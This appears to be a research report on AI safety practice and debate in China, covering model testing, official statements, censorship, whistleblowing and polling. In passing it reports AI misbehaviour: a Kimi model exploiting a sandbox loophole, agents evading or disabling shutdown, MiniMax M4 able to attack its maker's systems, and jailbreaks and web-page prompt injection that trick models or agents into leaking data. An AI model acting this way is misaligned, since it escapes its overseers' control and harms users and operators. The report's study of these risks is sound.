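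Concordia AI has the opposite incentives. It is based in Beijing and works with a state-backed laboratory, and DeepSeek has paid it to test a model. It gave its best ratings to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though these ties might give it reason to go easy on Chinese developers. CAICT works for a ministry that wants the industry to grow, and it relies on companies' cooperation. These pressures may have affected its decision to leave out names more than they affected the scores.

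Findings deserve the most confidence when testers with different interests agree on them. CAISI and Concordia AI found that many Chinese models have weaker safeguards on biological questions than GPT and Claude. CAISI, UK AISI and CAICT found that Chinese models would help with hacking, at least when the request looked like ordinary programming work. The results also suggest large differences between Chinese companies. Neo Research, for instance, found that a three-year-old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6.

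There is much less agreement on loss of control, because fewer testers look for it. The CAISI and UK AISI reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi cover abilities, hacking and safeguards. Most of the published results on whether Chinese models deceive people, copy themselves or resist shutdown come from two organizations in China, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### What testers can't reach

Outsiders can't test a model until they have access to it, and a company may first use it internally for months to write code or help train its successor. Loss of control could become a problem during that time. The public knows that MiniMax's M4 could attack the company's own systems only because MiniMax disclosed it.

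Closed models are easier to reach, but testers have to use them on the company's terms. An outsider who wants to test one of ByteDance's flagship Doubao models, for example, must send requests through ByteDance's service. The company can see the requests, block the account or change the model at any time. Testers also can't remove the filters to see how the model behaves without them. Government testers face such limits too. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 and attributed this to how the model was hosted.

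Tests also can't show why a safeguard is weak. If GLM-5.2 answers a sensitive biological question, the reason may be that Z.ai never considered the risk, lacked the biologists or computing power to deal with it, or decided that scientists would stop using the model if it refused too often. A shortage of computing power seems unlikely to be the main reason other Chinese models did worse than GLM-5.2, because Z.ai was on an American export blacklist and its model still refused more often than theirs.

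The hacking results more likely reflect a choice by the developers. Programmers and security firms want models that can find flaws and show how an attack would work, and Z.ai later trained GLM-5.3 to do this. Refusals are also of limited use in an open-weight model, because users can remove them. A developer could reasonably spend its time removing dangerous training data instead, as Moonshot did, and would then do badly on any test that counts refusals.

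## What is said in public in China about AI risk

Chinese scientists, lawyers and officials, including Xi Jinping, talk publicly about AI escaping human control, although many foreigners assume that nobody in China may discuss AI risk openly. They say much less about what any particular company is doing. This matters because tests of a finished model can't show whether its developer ignored a warning from its own staff. In the United States, the public has mostly learned such things from employees, journalists and politicians.

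### Scientists

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. He also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. More recently he has argued for building stronger defences faster, and he sees no point in holding AI back instead.

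Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had lost control of robots while the machines were still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only once robots were about as clever as humans. Zhang is also chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI safety services, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

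Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews the work of all three and finds their concerns reasonable but their proposals often vague. For instance, in a 2021 paper Huang suggests evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then says a paragraph later that this would be extremely difficult.

In a lecture in December 2025, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that the threat of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium. He also warned about deceptive models and about failures that spread from one AI agent to another.

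A report co-led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University describes AI as a risk to "even human survival". It proposes emergency protocols under which countries would suspend dangerous experiments and stop deploying certain models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh released it in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, which is organised by the CAC, China's main regulator of online speech. However, AI Safety in China notes that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety.

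Some of these public statements may be for show. Logogram calls it plausible that some experts comment on AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted scientists. But most of the statements it reviews are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be meant to deceive foreigners. Scholars avoid contradicting the Party, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a view.

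How these scientists spend their budgets is probably better evidence of what they believe than their public statements. Zhou's laboratory has one of the largest groups of AI safety researchers in China. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, although he has called for as much investment in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it.

### Draft AI laws

In 2023 the government announced plans for an AI law, but it has since become vaguer about them. Groups of legal scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University have published their own drafts.

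The CASS group is planning the fourth version of its draft. According to AI Safety in China, the new version would require developers to monitor, assess and prevent "systemic and catastrophic" crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. One of the group's leaders, Zhou Hui, has argued separately for a legal "safety valve" that would let China's cabinet, the State Council, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific dangerous systems. He wants strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse.

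The Nanjing draft is only 13 pages long and leaves the details to later regulations. It would also restrict how the state uses AI, and it lists large-scale unlawful surveillance among the prohibited uses.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that open-weight models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They want a permanent centre to track how these models spread and assess their risks.

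People also argue openly against an AI law. In April 2026, two articles in state media said that "conditions are not ripe" for a single national law and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. Chinese readers can therefore see disagreement about how much the law should restrict AI companies, though none of the participants accuses a particular company of being dangerous.

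### Xi Jinping and the official line

Xi Jinping gave the subject more prominence in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and near the end spoke of measures "to forestall loss of control". Most of the speech was about economic growth, open source and help for developing countries.

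In DigiChina's collection of specialist comments, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that Xi's speech at the conference was the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control specifically in AI. He had raised the problem in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, and state media then began to mention it too. Arcesati warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese AI policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. She doesn't think the speech shows that China's leaders worry about alignment the way foreign safety researchers do.

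Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, gives more weight to where the safety passage came in the speech. Xi made AI safety the second of his four main points, whereas leaders used to leave it until the end or mention it in a list with other topics. Lu says they did so because the risks seemed distant to officials while Chinese models were far behind.

In September the minister of state security published an essay on six risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and see calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to *How China is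 preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026).

A Chinese scientist can therefore safely say that AI might escape human control and that the state should prevent it, but would probably be less comfortable saying that China should stop building more powerful models. Huang signed his pause letter in 2023, before the issue became such a point of dispute with Washington. A scientist who signed a similar letter today might appear to side with the United States.

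Business leaders also differ in public. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating, and suggested that developers might have to speed up to "also feel the risks". A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

### OpenClaw, AI companions and jobs

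Warnings about AI can reach a large audience in China. OpenClaw, an open-source agent from abroad, became so popular in early 2026 that government bodies issued a series of warnings about it. The national cyber-emergency centre warned in March that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and that it might misunderstand what its user wanted. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on this more than 100,000 times. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's nickname. The manual was viewed more than a million times on the social network Xiaohongshu.

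These warnings were mainly about data leaks, malicious plug-ins and misinformation, so they don't show that the public worries about AI taking over. They also didn't require anyone to criticise a Chinese developer, because OpenClaw came from abroad. But they introduced many people, through a practical example, to the idea that an agent might do something its user didn't intend.

People have also argued openly about regulation. The CAC's December 2025 draft rules for AI companions provoked a "heated discussion" in the Chinese AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. Geopolitechs called a proposed restriction on training models with users' conversations "pretty burdensome", because companies would need separate consent from each user. It also asked what should happen if a parent demanded that a company delete a 15-year-old's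 conversations with a virtual companion and the teenager objected.

The debate about jobs is even livelier. In June 2026 the official trade union newspaper warned that 70 million jobs faced displacement and called for oversight of algorithms, according to *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026). Economists have warned that AI could worsen the country's economic imbalances. On 23 October the State Council told local governments to "exercise prudence" about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers it new for officials to call so clearly for slower adoption.

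Some public writing about AI risk is humorous. Bob Chen, a venture capital investor, wrote a viral spoof about an AI crisis in 2028, in which civil servants keep their jobs by holding meetings in old-fashioned rooms where nobody records anything. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that he meant it mostly as a joke.

### What censors remove

The best-known research on Chinese censorship helps explain why so much public discussion of AI risk is allowed. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the government than praise. They concentrated on posts about events that might bring people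 together outside the state's control, even when the posts supported the government.

After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour spread in China that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. Although the topic had little to do with politics, censors removed many posts about the salt, presumably because the rumour had moved crowds without the state's approval.

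The first study only observed posts that other people had written, so an unnoticed difference between them might have explained the pattern. In 2014 the same researchers published an experiment in *Science*. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites, submitted 1,200 posts written for the study, and randomly assigned what each account posted. They also set up their own social media site and asked Chinese software companies how to censor it. Posts about real events with the potential for collective action were again much more likely to disappear, while criticism of leaders and policies usually stayed up.

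The Chinese government deletes posts, but Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that most control works through friction and distraction. Friction makes information slower or more annoying to find. For example, the government blocks foreign websites that people can still reach with special software, but most people don't bother. Distraction means filling the internet with other material. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly cheerful posts that changed the subject.

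Later researchers have challenged the idea that criticism is safe. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that some of the tolerated criticism concerned policies the government had asked for comments on. Censors may tolerate less outside such consultations. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who Not What*, studied which users a social media platform reported to the authorities and found that a user's identity often mattered more than the content. They argue that the Party worries about influential people who could become rival leaders.

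The original data are also more than a decade old, and censors now have better tools. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that uses powerful AI and covers both public and private communication. Reading every post has become much easier, so censors have less need to concentrate on the most dangerous ones. Officials may also have become less tolerant of pessimism. *China Punishes 'Excessively Pessimistic' Social Media Users* (The New York Times, October 2025) reported on penalties for people whose posts were deemed too negative.

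### Which statements about AI are likely to survive

This research suggests roughly how censors would treat different statements about AI. The examples below are invented, and the last column is a prediction.

| Post | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "AI agents may one day escape human control" | Safe, since Xi has said something similar |
| "The draft AI rules would not protect teenagers" | Usually safe while the CAC is asking for comments |
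| "Company A releases models without testing them for biological risks" | Uncertain, and the company might complain or sue |
| "The CAC checks chatbots for politics and ignores real dangers" | Risky, especially from someone with many followers |
| "Meet outside Company A's office on Saturday to demand a pause" | Very likely to disappear |

The 2013 study also found that censors were especially quick to remove criticism of censorship. Arguing that content controls distract companies from frontier risk is therefore more sensitive than giving a general warning about superintelligence.

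Making information harder to reach affects the public more than specialists. Many American researchers discuss AI risk on X, which China blocks. Logogram notes that Chinese AI researchers, particularly younger ones, often follow these discussions anyway. People in China who are only mildly curious about AI probably don't.

No well-documented case has come to light of Chinese censors removing a post because it warned about frontier risk. The CAC said in September 2026 that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. But according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the campaign targeted material such as AI-generated falsehoods, violent or vulgar content and impersonation. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that warnings about frontier risk are safe to post, because few people archive Chinese posts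 about AI safety and deleted posts are hard to find.

### What is hard to find

Public criticism of a named Chinese developer's safety practices seems rare inside China. Concordia AI has published unflattering results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but CAICT left out the names of the models it rated high risk. The report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a hacking test came from an American company, Frontier Security.

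Independent campaign groups also seem to be rare or absent. Activists in Britain and the United States have protested outside AI companies' offices, but activists doing the same in China would be organising the kind of collective action that censors look for. Concordia AI is the closest thing to an independent safety group in Beijing, but it advises people instead of campaigning. It recently joined TC260's working group on AI safety, which gives it a say in drafting standards and a reason to stay on good terms with officials. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, finds that China's proposals for governing AI internationally also give little attention to non-governmental groups.

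Chinese technology workers have occasionally organised in public. In 2019 they used GitHub, an American site for sharing code, to run 996.ICU, a campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. It attracted a great deal of support. Web browsers made by several Chinese companies then blocked the page, but the workers' complaint had some official support. State media criticised excessive overtime, and in 2021 China's highest court declared such schedules illegal.

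At least one apparent whistleblower at a Chinese AI laboratory has also gone public. In July 2025, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models published a long letter on GitHub alleging that colleagues had passed off other companies' models as their own. Huawei's laboratory had already denied copying Alibaba's Qwen. The letter was about honesty and credit rather than frontier risk, but someone could expose a neglected safety problem in the same way.

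Investigative journalism has declined but not disappeared. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, describes a rare public criticism of the media, a WeChat essay arguing that newspapers are closing because they gave up reporting the news, not just because readers moved online.

Despite limits on public debate, journalists in China can sometimes expose a safety problem caused by large companies' software and prompt the state to respond. The best example is an article about delivery drivers that the magazine Renwu published in September 2020. It described how platforms' algorithms pushed drivers to take dangerous risks to arrive on time. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* says the article caused public outrage, after which state media also criticised the conditions. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for such workers. But readers met delivery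 drivers every day, and it would be harder to interest the public in a model that disables its shutdown script in a laboratory.

### How news of a neglected safety team gets out

For comparison, the same kind of problem at OpenAI became public through several channels. In July 2023 the company promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024. One, Jan Leike, wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

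| Channel | What it revealed at OpenAI | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The team was due 20% of computing power | No known promise of this kind |
| Departing employee | The team struggled for computing power | Possible, but risky under a real name |
| Business press | Fortune's sources said the team never got the 20% | Exists, and publishes some leaks |
| Staff open letter | Employees feared retaliation for raising concerns | The Huawei letter and 996.ICU are partial precedents |
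| Legislators | Senators asked about the 20%, and a former team member testified | No known equivalent for an AI developer |

Each of these channels made the next one more useful. Without the original promise, reporters could not have shown that OpenAI had broken it. Leike's post gave them a reason to ask other employees, and the senators could then quote a specific figure in their letter. Vox also revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and the company then dropped the restriction. Still, nobody outside OpenAI ever learned exactly how much computing power the team received.

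If ByteDance halved the computing power of a team working on loss of control, the business press might find out. KrASIA's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* shows that the technology news site 36Kr learned about the company's new AI data and safety department from several independent sources, and published the story although ByteDance had not responded to its questions. Chinese journalists can evidently get people inside ByteDance to talk. But a new department is fairly good news for a company, so these sources had less to fear than someone who described a safety team in decline.

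A researcher who resigned could post about the cuts on WeChat. The post might survive for a while, but the researcher would have to consider future employers, any confidentiality agreement and ByteDance's ability to have it taken down. An anonymous letter on GitHub would be safer but harder to believe. The researcher could also tell the CAC, because China's generative AI rules allow users to report violations. The CAC might decide that there was no violation to investigate, since no rule sets a minimum size for a loss-of-control team. If it did act on the report, the public might never find out.

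China's national legislature does not normally question company founders in televised hearings, as the US Congress has done. In either country, a stock market listing can force a company to disclose some information. Anthropic warned investors about existential dangers in its prospectus, according to Thorbecke. Z.ai and MiniMax have also published prospectuses, but ByteDance has no listed shares.

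Outsiders therefore have to guess whether DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities. An anonymous source has claimed that it does so before release, without telling anyone. The LessWrong article *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. That estimate may be reasonable, but it would be unnecessary if more DeepSeek employees could speak openly.

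American channels for raising concerns worked at OpenAI partly because its employees were famous, could easily find other jobs, and had journalists competing for their stories. Staff at a less prominent American company might have stayed silent. The comparison also looks worse for China because foreigners see complaints about OpenAI in English but might not notice a complaint about StepFun on a Chinese forum.

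### Advice in private

A defender of the Chinese system could argue that safety doesn't depend on public pressure, because experts can advise officials directly. Such advice does reach senior leaders. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo on AI, has also warned about loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Canada-based AI pioneer who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, met privately with Chinese officials during a visit. Xi later began speaking about loss of control. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether these conversations persuaded him, but his remarks are consistent with some influence.

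The rules on AI companions are a better-documented case. The CAC issued the final version in April 2026, less than four months after the draft. AI Safety in China compared the two:

| Subject | December draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | All human-like AI that interacts emotionally | Only "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions such as tutoring |
| Users at risk of suicide | A person must take over the conversation | The company must take "necessary intervention measures" |
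| Children | One special mode for minors | Several modes by age, and no virtual partners for minors |

The CAC changed several points between the draft and the final text, making the rules easier for companies to follow and giving children more protection. It had published the draft and people had criticised it openly, so not all the advice it received was private. The final text does not show whether officials were listening to scholars, companies, parents or each other.

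Advice on a national AI law has achieved much less. The scholars have published detailed drafts, have the support of prestigious institutions and explicitly discuss catastrophic risk. The government announced its plan for a law in 2023, but there is still no law, and Zhou Hui's proposed power to halt dangerous systems remains a proposal. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. Officials may also prefer to keep their existing powers vague. Supporters of Zhou's proposal can keep publishing articles, but they cannot campaign openly to make the delay embarrassing for the government.

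Private advice also depends on what the advisers know. Zhou Bowen's laboratory can test open-weight models, so he can tell TC260 that agents sometimes evade shutdown. To report that ByteDance had cut a safety team, he would need someone at the company to tell him. Officials can demand such information, but the filing tests don't cover it, and companies have little reason to volunteer it.

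## What interviews and surveys reveal

People at Chinese AI companies who would not criticise their employer in public may still talk frankly to a visitor. Several foreign specialists visited China in July 2026 and published what they heard, mostly without naming the speakers. Pollsters have also asked Chinese citizens and students about AI. These accounts and polls are the best available evidence of what people in and around the labs believe, but the answers depend heavily on who was asked and how.

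### Safety as a compliance duty

Graylin heard in Shanghai that labs treat safety as a compliance duty and rarely make loss of control a priority. Regulators also focus on content, so Graylin thought foreign proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress in Beijing. Joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or weapons had better prospects.

Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host, spent two weeks in China that month. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he suggests that companies and officials have settled on letting the government set the standards. A company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. This could explain why Z.ai had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The norm can't be absolute, since DeepSeek published a risk policy in December.

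Labenz also heard that companies deal with the CAC every week, and sometimes every day. In 2023 the authorities blocked chatbot launches for about six months while they wrote the rules. Compliance is a large and continuous part of these companies' work, so it's understandable that staff think of safety in those terms.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has studied Chinese AI policy for years. In a spring interview, Shao's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026), he distinguished between talking about catastrophic risks, putting them into official documents, and acting on them through binding rules or company tests. He saw a large increase in talk and some inclusion in official documents. He found companies' actions "quite opaque", but was fairly confident that their testing was nowhere near as intensive as at OpenAI or Anthropic. He considered this fairly normal, because a company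 that is behind expects others to encounter the dangers first.

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders argued that their firms were reducing risks in their own way and should not be judged by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. They have a point about some risks, because countries reasonably disagree about what a chatbot may say about religion or whether a teenager may have a virtual partner. But a pathogen is equally dangerous everywhere, so cultural differences are a poor reason not to test whether a model helps people grow one.

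### The computing-power argument

Some of the people who told Graylin that American chip controls reduce safety testing added that Washington would allow them more chips if it really cared about safety. That argument supports the request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai, to take Chinese firms off US sanctions and export-control lists.

Tu Jinhao, an 18-year-old who had been an intern at DeepSeek when it released R1, discussed safety work on the Chinese podcast Crossing in an episode published in February 2026. He said Chinese companies were still catching up and put all their computing power into training models, leaving none for safety experiments. He thought foreign companies did more, but that only Anthropic had made many discoveries. tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism* calls Tu a "former researcher", which overstates his seniority,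 and an intern may not know how a company divides its chips. Still, he was speaking in Chinese to a Chinese audience, under his own name, and had no obvious reason to lobby Washington.

Tu also mentioned OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI had far more chips than any Chinese start-up, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of computing power and spends 5 on safety, while a Chinese lab has 20. If the Chinese lab cared equally about safety, it would spend 1, so the shortage wouldn't explain spending nothing.

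The argument is also stronger for research than for testing. Finding a training method that makes a model more honest can require training many versions of it, while checking a finished model is often much cheaper. The British government's testers put the cost of each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42, and a company that can train such a model can afford a few hundred runs at that price. Human experts and safe testing environments cost more, but export controls don't restrict them.

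### A growing research community

Triolo left the same conference much more hopeful than Graylin. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Zhou Bowen presented a plan for testing models and agents throughout their development. According to Triolo, groups in Shanghai build much of the testing infrastructure, while groups in Beijing, including those at Tsinghua University and around Zeng Yi, work out which risks to test for. He thinks China has largely settled whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions.

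Just before the conference, Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers named centres in London and Berkeley as examples to follow. The slides credited earlier work by Western groups such as Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for deception and dangerous autonomy. Labenz could find no coverage of the launch in English. By contrast, a large Chinese technology company told him it has an AI agent read the American safety debate and write a report on it every day.

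At another event, Labenz saw a talk on isolating a model's hazardous abilities in separate parts of its network, so that a developer could remove them or switch them off. This would be particularly useful for open-weight models. His team later searched in English and Chinese and found no paper, so this seems to be safety work that somebody had done but not published, and a count of papers would have missed it.

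The published work has grown quickly too. Labenz cites Concordia AI's database, which shows that Chinese researchers published a couple of frontier safety papers a month in 2023 and between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted about six a month for the middle of 2023, which would make the increase roughly ninefold. Most of the leading groups in that report were at universities. One was at ByteDance, but its staff in the United States had done the relevant research. The number of papers could therefore grow quickly even if Chinese companies did little safety research.

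Labenz agrees that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, but he attributes most of the difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, which also stood out in Concordia AI's tests. He says that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. This is consistent with the SemiAnalysis finding that only 3.6% of releases had results, because a company needs to publish only once to count among the five.

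### Whom the visitors met

Graylin, Triolo and Labenz all attended the same conference and may well have talked to some of the same people, so their reports are not independent samples. People who speak to foreigners at such events are also likely to be senior, fluent in English and used to presenting their institution well. The reports probably leave out any junior engineers who think the safety tests are a sham.

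Anonymity helps people speak, but it stops readers from checking whether "several" labs means three or eight. Visitors also have reasons to be polite, because they need invitations and introductions for their next trip. Labenz paid his own way and accepted only about half a dozen meals, which removes one source of bias, but Anthropic, one of the two companies he praises, sponsored his episode. None of these visitors simply flattered their hosts, though. Labenz began with the weakness of Chinese safeguards, and Triolo pointed out that Shanghai AI Laboratory lacks the independence and legal powers of a proper examiner.

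Visitors can also misjudge researchers' views by asking the wrong question. Labenz asked a professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they thought a catastrophe was, as some Americans do. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. A visitor who asked only this might have concluded that the professor wasn't worried. Graylin found that Chinese labs define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work", so a founder who says it is coming soon may not be predicting anything very frightening.

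Sheehan's method partly avoids these problems. He asks groups of Chinese and American policy specialists to rank a list of AI risks and then discuss the results. In early 2024, the Chinese side ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. About a year later, some of the same people told him their thinking had changed a great deal, so the change can't be explained by his having talked to different people. However, they are still a small group who take part in exchanges with Americans.

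More than one policy specialist told Sheehan that a minor incident in Wuhan had helped to change official thinking. Baidu was introducing driverless taxis there when a local taxi company published an open letter against them. A few days later one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian, and a large online argument followed. Sheehan says that Xi does not personally write AI policy, and that the people who work out the details respond to public anger. China has had no comparable incident involving frontier AI risk, so officials have to hear about that risk from experts.

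### Did labs face pressure to close their models?

Lab leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their weights. This seemed to contradict a Reuters report, published ten days before the conference, that officials were considering limits on the best models.

Graylin's suggestion that the labs might not know about the limits is hard to believe, because the report was public and the commerce ministry had reportedly called in several developers. Even if the people Graylin met worked elsewhere, they would have read the news. Graylin also suggested that officials might disagree, which is more plausible because they had not yet decided anything. The lab leaders may also have been discreet. Foreign developers are less likely to build on a model if they expect its successors to be closed, and few founders would describe a confidential meeting with a ministry to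 a visitor from an American think tank.

The simplest explanation is that both accounts were true. An official who asks a company how export controls would affect it is considering limits, but is not yet pressing the company to close its models. October's draft rules, which offered automatic licences for open-source releases, fit this reading. Sheehan had said in the spring that he saw signs of official concern about open weights, but not enough to call it a shift. He considered Alibaba's closed models a business decision.

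The interviews did not reveal what officials were worried about. A contributor to DigiChina was unsure whether the discussion came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing technology to foreigners. Graylin might have learned more by asking whether any official had discussed foreign access with the company in the past three months, because that question is harder to answer misleadingly without lying.

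### What the public thinks

International polls consistently find that Chinese people are far more positive about AI than Americans are. *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025) reports an Edelman poll from that November, and Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* gives other polling figures.

| Poll | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, November 2025 | People who trust AI | 87% | 32% |
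| KPMG and an Australian university, 2025 | Willing to trust AI's output and share information with it at work | 73% | 52% |
| KPMG and an Australian university, 2025 | Use AI intentionally | 88% | 48% |
| Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | See more benefit than harm in AI | Over 85% | Under 45% |

Pollsters usually reach Chinese respondents through online panels, which lean towards educated people in cities. But this alone is unlikely to explain the 55-point difference in the Edelman poll.

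Asterisk argues that the survey questions are too crude to separate enthusiasm from fear. More than 24 million workers had lost jobs in China's state sector by the end of 1999, and many people learned that anyone who missed the next opportunity would be left behind. In 2026, people queued outside technology companies to have OpenClaw installed. A clerk in that queue might fear losing her job and need AI to keep it. She could honestly tell a pollster that AI is beneficial without being optimistic about it.

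These polls also don't cover frontier risk. Many Chinese people see warnings of an AI catastrophe as remote and Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The report suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Labenz heard similar confidence about open weights. Officials believe they could remove a dangerous model from Chinese platforms and cloud services, and he thinks they might even find hidden copies by their electricity use. He points out that no other government could do this, so the release could not be undone outside China.

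### What students and researchers think

The most detailed survey about AI risk dates from April 2024. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, where many future officials and AI researchers study. They took several questions from a 2023 survey of American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

| View | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
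|---|---|---|
| Support pausing large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 51% |
| Worry little or not at all about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% |
| AI will probably become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |

The students were less keen than the Americans on a pause, but they worried more about AI in their own lives. But only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. When asked to rank the likely causes of human extinction, both groups put AI last.

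The comparison is limited because elite students differ from the general public in any country, and because AI improved a lot in the year between the surveys. Translation is also a problem, since "transformative AI" has no natural Chinese equivalent and Corvino and Li instead used a phrase that means "frontier AI". Their survey also predates DeepSeek-R1, capable agents and Xi's warnings about loss of control, so students might well answer differently today.

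Small changes in a question's wording can affect survey answers as much as the respondents' nationality. In a survey of Chinese respondents by the Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing organisation run by Zeng Yi, about 27% supported a six-month pause for systems more powerful than GPT-4, but fewer than 6% wanted to stop all research on large models. Yet 91% thought an ethics and safety framework should be compulsory for every large model used in social services. A journalist could accurately cite this survey as evidence that the Chinese public wants strict rules or that it wants no slowdown.

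Evidence about AI researchers is much thinner. The same centre asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. About 76% thought it was achievable, though most didn't expect it before 2050. No recent public survey appears to cover staff at the leading Chinese developers. Low concern about extinction wouldn't set them apart from researchers elsewhere. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers in a British-led survey named existential risk as their main worry, although more were concerned about controlling future systems.

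### Safe answers and list experiments

People sometimes tell pollsters what seems safe instead of what they think, which political scientists call preference falsification. The students in Corvino and Li's survey were anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payments of 3 to 20 yuan, so some may have wondered who else would see their answers.

A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their view. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Suppose 500 people see three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and say only how many are true of them. The other 500 see the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the Communist Party".

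| | Average number of true statements |
|---|---|
| Group with three statements | 1.8 |
| Group with four statements | 2.4 |
| Difference | 0.6 |

Because people were assigned to the lists at random, the fourth statement should account for the difference between the groups. If the second group's average is 0.6 higher, about 60% of that group support the Party, though nobody can tell which ones. If 92% say they support it when asked directly, around 32% may be hiding their view.

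If none of the harmless statements applies to someone, the method fails to hide their view, because answering "zero" would reveal that they don't support the Party. The method is also imprecise. With a typical spread of answers, the margin of error here would be about 11 points either way, compared with 2 points for asking 1,000 people directly. Reducing it to 3 points would require nearly 14,000 people.

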